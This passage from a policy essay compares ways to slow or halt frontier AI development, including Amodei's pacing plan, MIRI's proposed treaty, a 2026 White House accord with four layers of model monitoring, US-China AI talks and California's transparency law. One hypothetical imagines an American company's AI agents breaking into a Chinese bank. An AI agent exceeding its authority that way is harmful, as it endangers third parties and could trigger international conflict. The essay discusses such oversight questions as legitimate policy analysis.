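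Inspection is useful only if both sides know what they have promised. Anthropic says that a credible pause has to specify what would trigger it, what would end it and who would judge. Without an agreed trigger, each country can claim the danger hasn't arrived yet. Without an agreed end, each may start preparing to resume for fear that the other will do so first. If each country judges itself, neither has much reason to believe the other. Anthropic's 14-day waiting period has a trigger and an end, but the company judges its own compliance.

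### A slower frontier or an international halt

Amodei calls stopping AI development "infeasible and undesirable". The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the dangers of superintelligence, wants governments to do it anyway. It proposed a treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), which differs from Amodei's plan in these ways:

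| | Amodei's three steps | MIRI's agreement |
|---|---|---|
| **Who acts** | Companies, then democratic governments, then China if possible | A coalition led by the US and China |
| **What they limit** | How fast frontier AI improves | The size of training runs, and research that leads towards superintelligence |
| **What continues** | Frontier development, more slowly | Use of today's AI |
| **How they catch a cheat** | Embedded evaluators, with checks on China still to be worked out | Tracking chips and verifying what they are doing |
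| **When it ends** | As safety work catches up | When people can build superintelligence safely |

The two plans differ mainly because their supporters disagree about how long safety research will take. If it takes a year or two, American companies might be able to make most of that time available on their own. Lifland, who expects it to take many years, considers a deal with China close to essential. He wants a pause first, partly to show China that the US is serious. If China were determined to race regardless, he would resume development, but as slowly as possible without losing.

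The US may lose less of its lead by slowing down first than one would expect. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues point out that Chinese companies learn from American models and steal American methods, so they would slow down too. Suppose the US is eight months ahead and stops for four. If China carried on at full speed, the lead would fall to four months. If half of China's progress had come from American work and that help ended immediately, the lead would fall only to six months. The help would actually fade gradually, because Chinese companies could keep learning from models already on sale.

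Leicht thinks that halting AI and then resuming in a worse position would be a blunder. Supporters of a halt also have to explain what happens if negotiations fail. If they do fail, Westover would have the US sabotage Chinese AI to gain time for safety work, which could start the kind of conflict that Rendall and colleagues fear. Amodei wants to keep export controls on chips while seeking China's cooperation on safety. This would preserve some of the US lead, but China would have to accept limits while the US tries to hold it back.

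### What exists so far

The companies' main joint commitment is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed on 29 September 2026. (Trump prefers "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence", and that day he ordered federal agencies to adopt it.) According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, each company should have four layers of control:

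- monitoring of what its models can do and how they behave, during both training and deployment
- an internal team that checks whether the monitoring works
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that receives everyone's reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. The accord covers training, so it reaches further into development than the June executive order. But it creates no legal duties, and none of its four layers requires a company to wait. Trump called it "morally binding". Basu (2026) summed up the terms in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing. Amodei signed but told reporters it was only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks presented it as proof that the companies were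 accepting responsibility.

That same month, during Xi Jinping's state visit, the US and China agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) also announced a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, and Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) confirmed both. If an American company's agents broke into a Chinese bank, officials could use the channel to explain that nobody had ordered an attack. This could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding, but it would not slow the development of such agents.

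The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported that they agreed to set some basic safety rules, shortly after the US had tightened its limits on chip exports. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reported that Xi asked for cooperation to keep AI under human control, while Trump opposed global regulation. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent said the two had agreed that people should always take part in military decisions that use AI. That agreement covers a human checkpoint on the use of AI, but neither country has agreed to one on its development.

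California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, comes closer. It requires the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks from using their models internally, and to regularly send the state summaries of their assessments of those risks. These requirements provide information but don't stop a company that meets them from using its models. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* points out that New York also requires published safety frameworks, and recommends that a federal law add regular risk reports and independent evaluation.

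### Do such rules protect the leaders?

Karpf's broader objection to pacing is that the industry is proposing to police itself. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can cause a race to the bottom, but points out that Amodei's company, Anthropic, is currently winning the race. He also doubts that Amodei's moral concerns and financial interests can align, since Anthropic was pressing ahead with its stock-market listing.

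Whether pacing would protect the leading companies depends on the rule. Audits and safety cases cost a small developer about as much as a large one, so they favour large companies. A rule that capped research at 15% of each company's chips could favour them even more. A company with millions of customers can use its other chips to serve them, but a start-up that only does research would have to leave most of its chips idle. The company with the most chips would also still have the most chips for research.

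Blocking only the most capable models narrows the leader's lead, because followers can continue until they reach the same threshold. A leader's support for such a rule is therefore some evidence of sincerity, though the leader would still benefit if the rule prevented anyone from overtaking the leader.

Lawmakers can exempt smaller companies, and Lawfare notes that Amodei has repeatedly argued for exempting those that aren't at the frontier. California's law already puts its heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. But revenue is a poor guide to danger, because a small, well-funded laboratory could have an extremely capable model and no customers. An exemption based on capability or computing power would miss fewer dangerous models.
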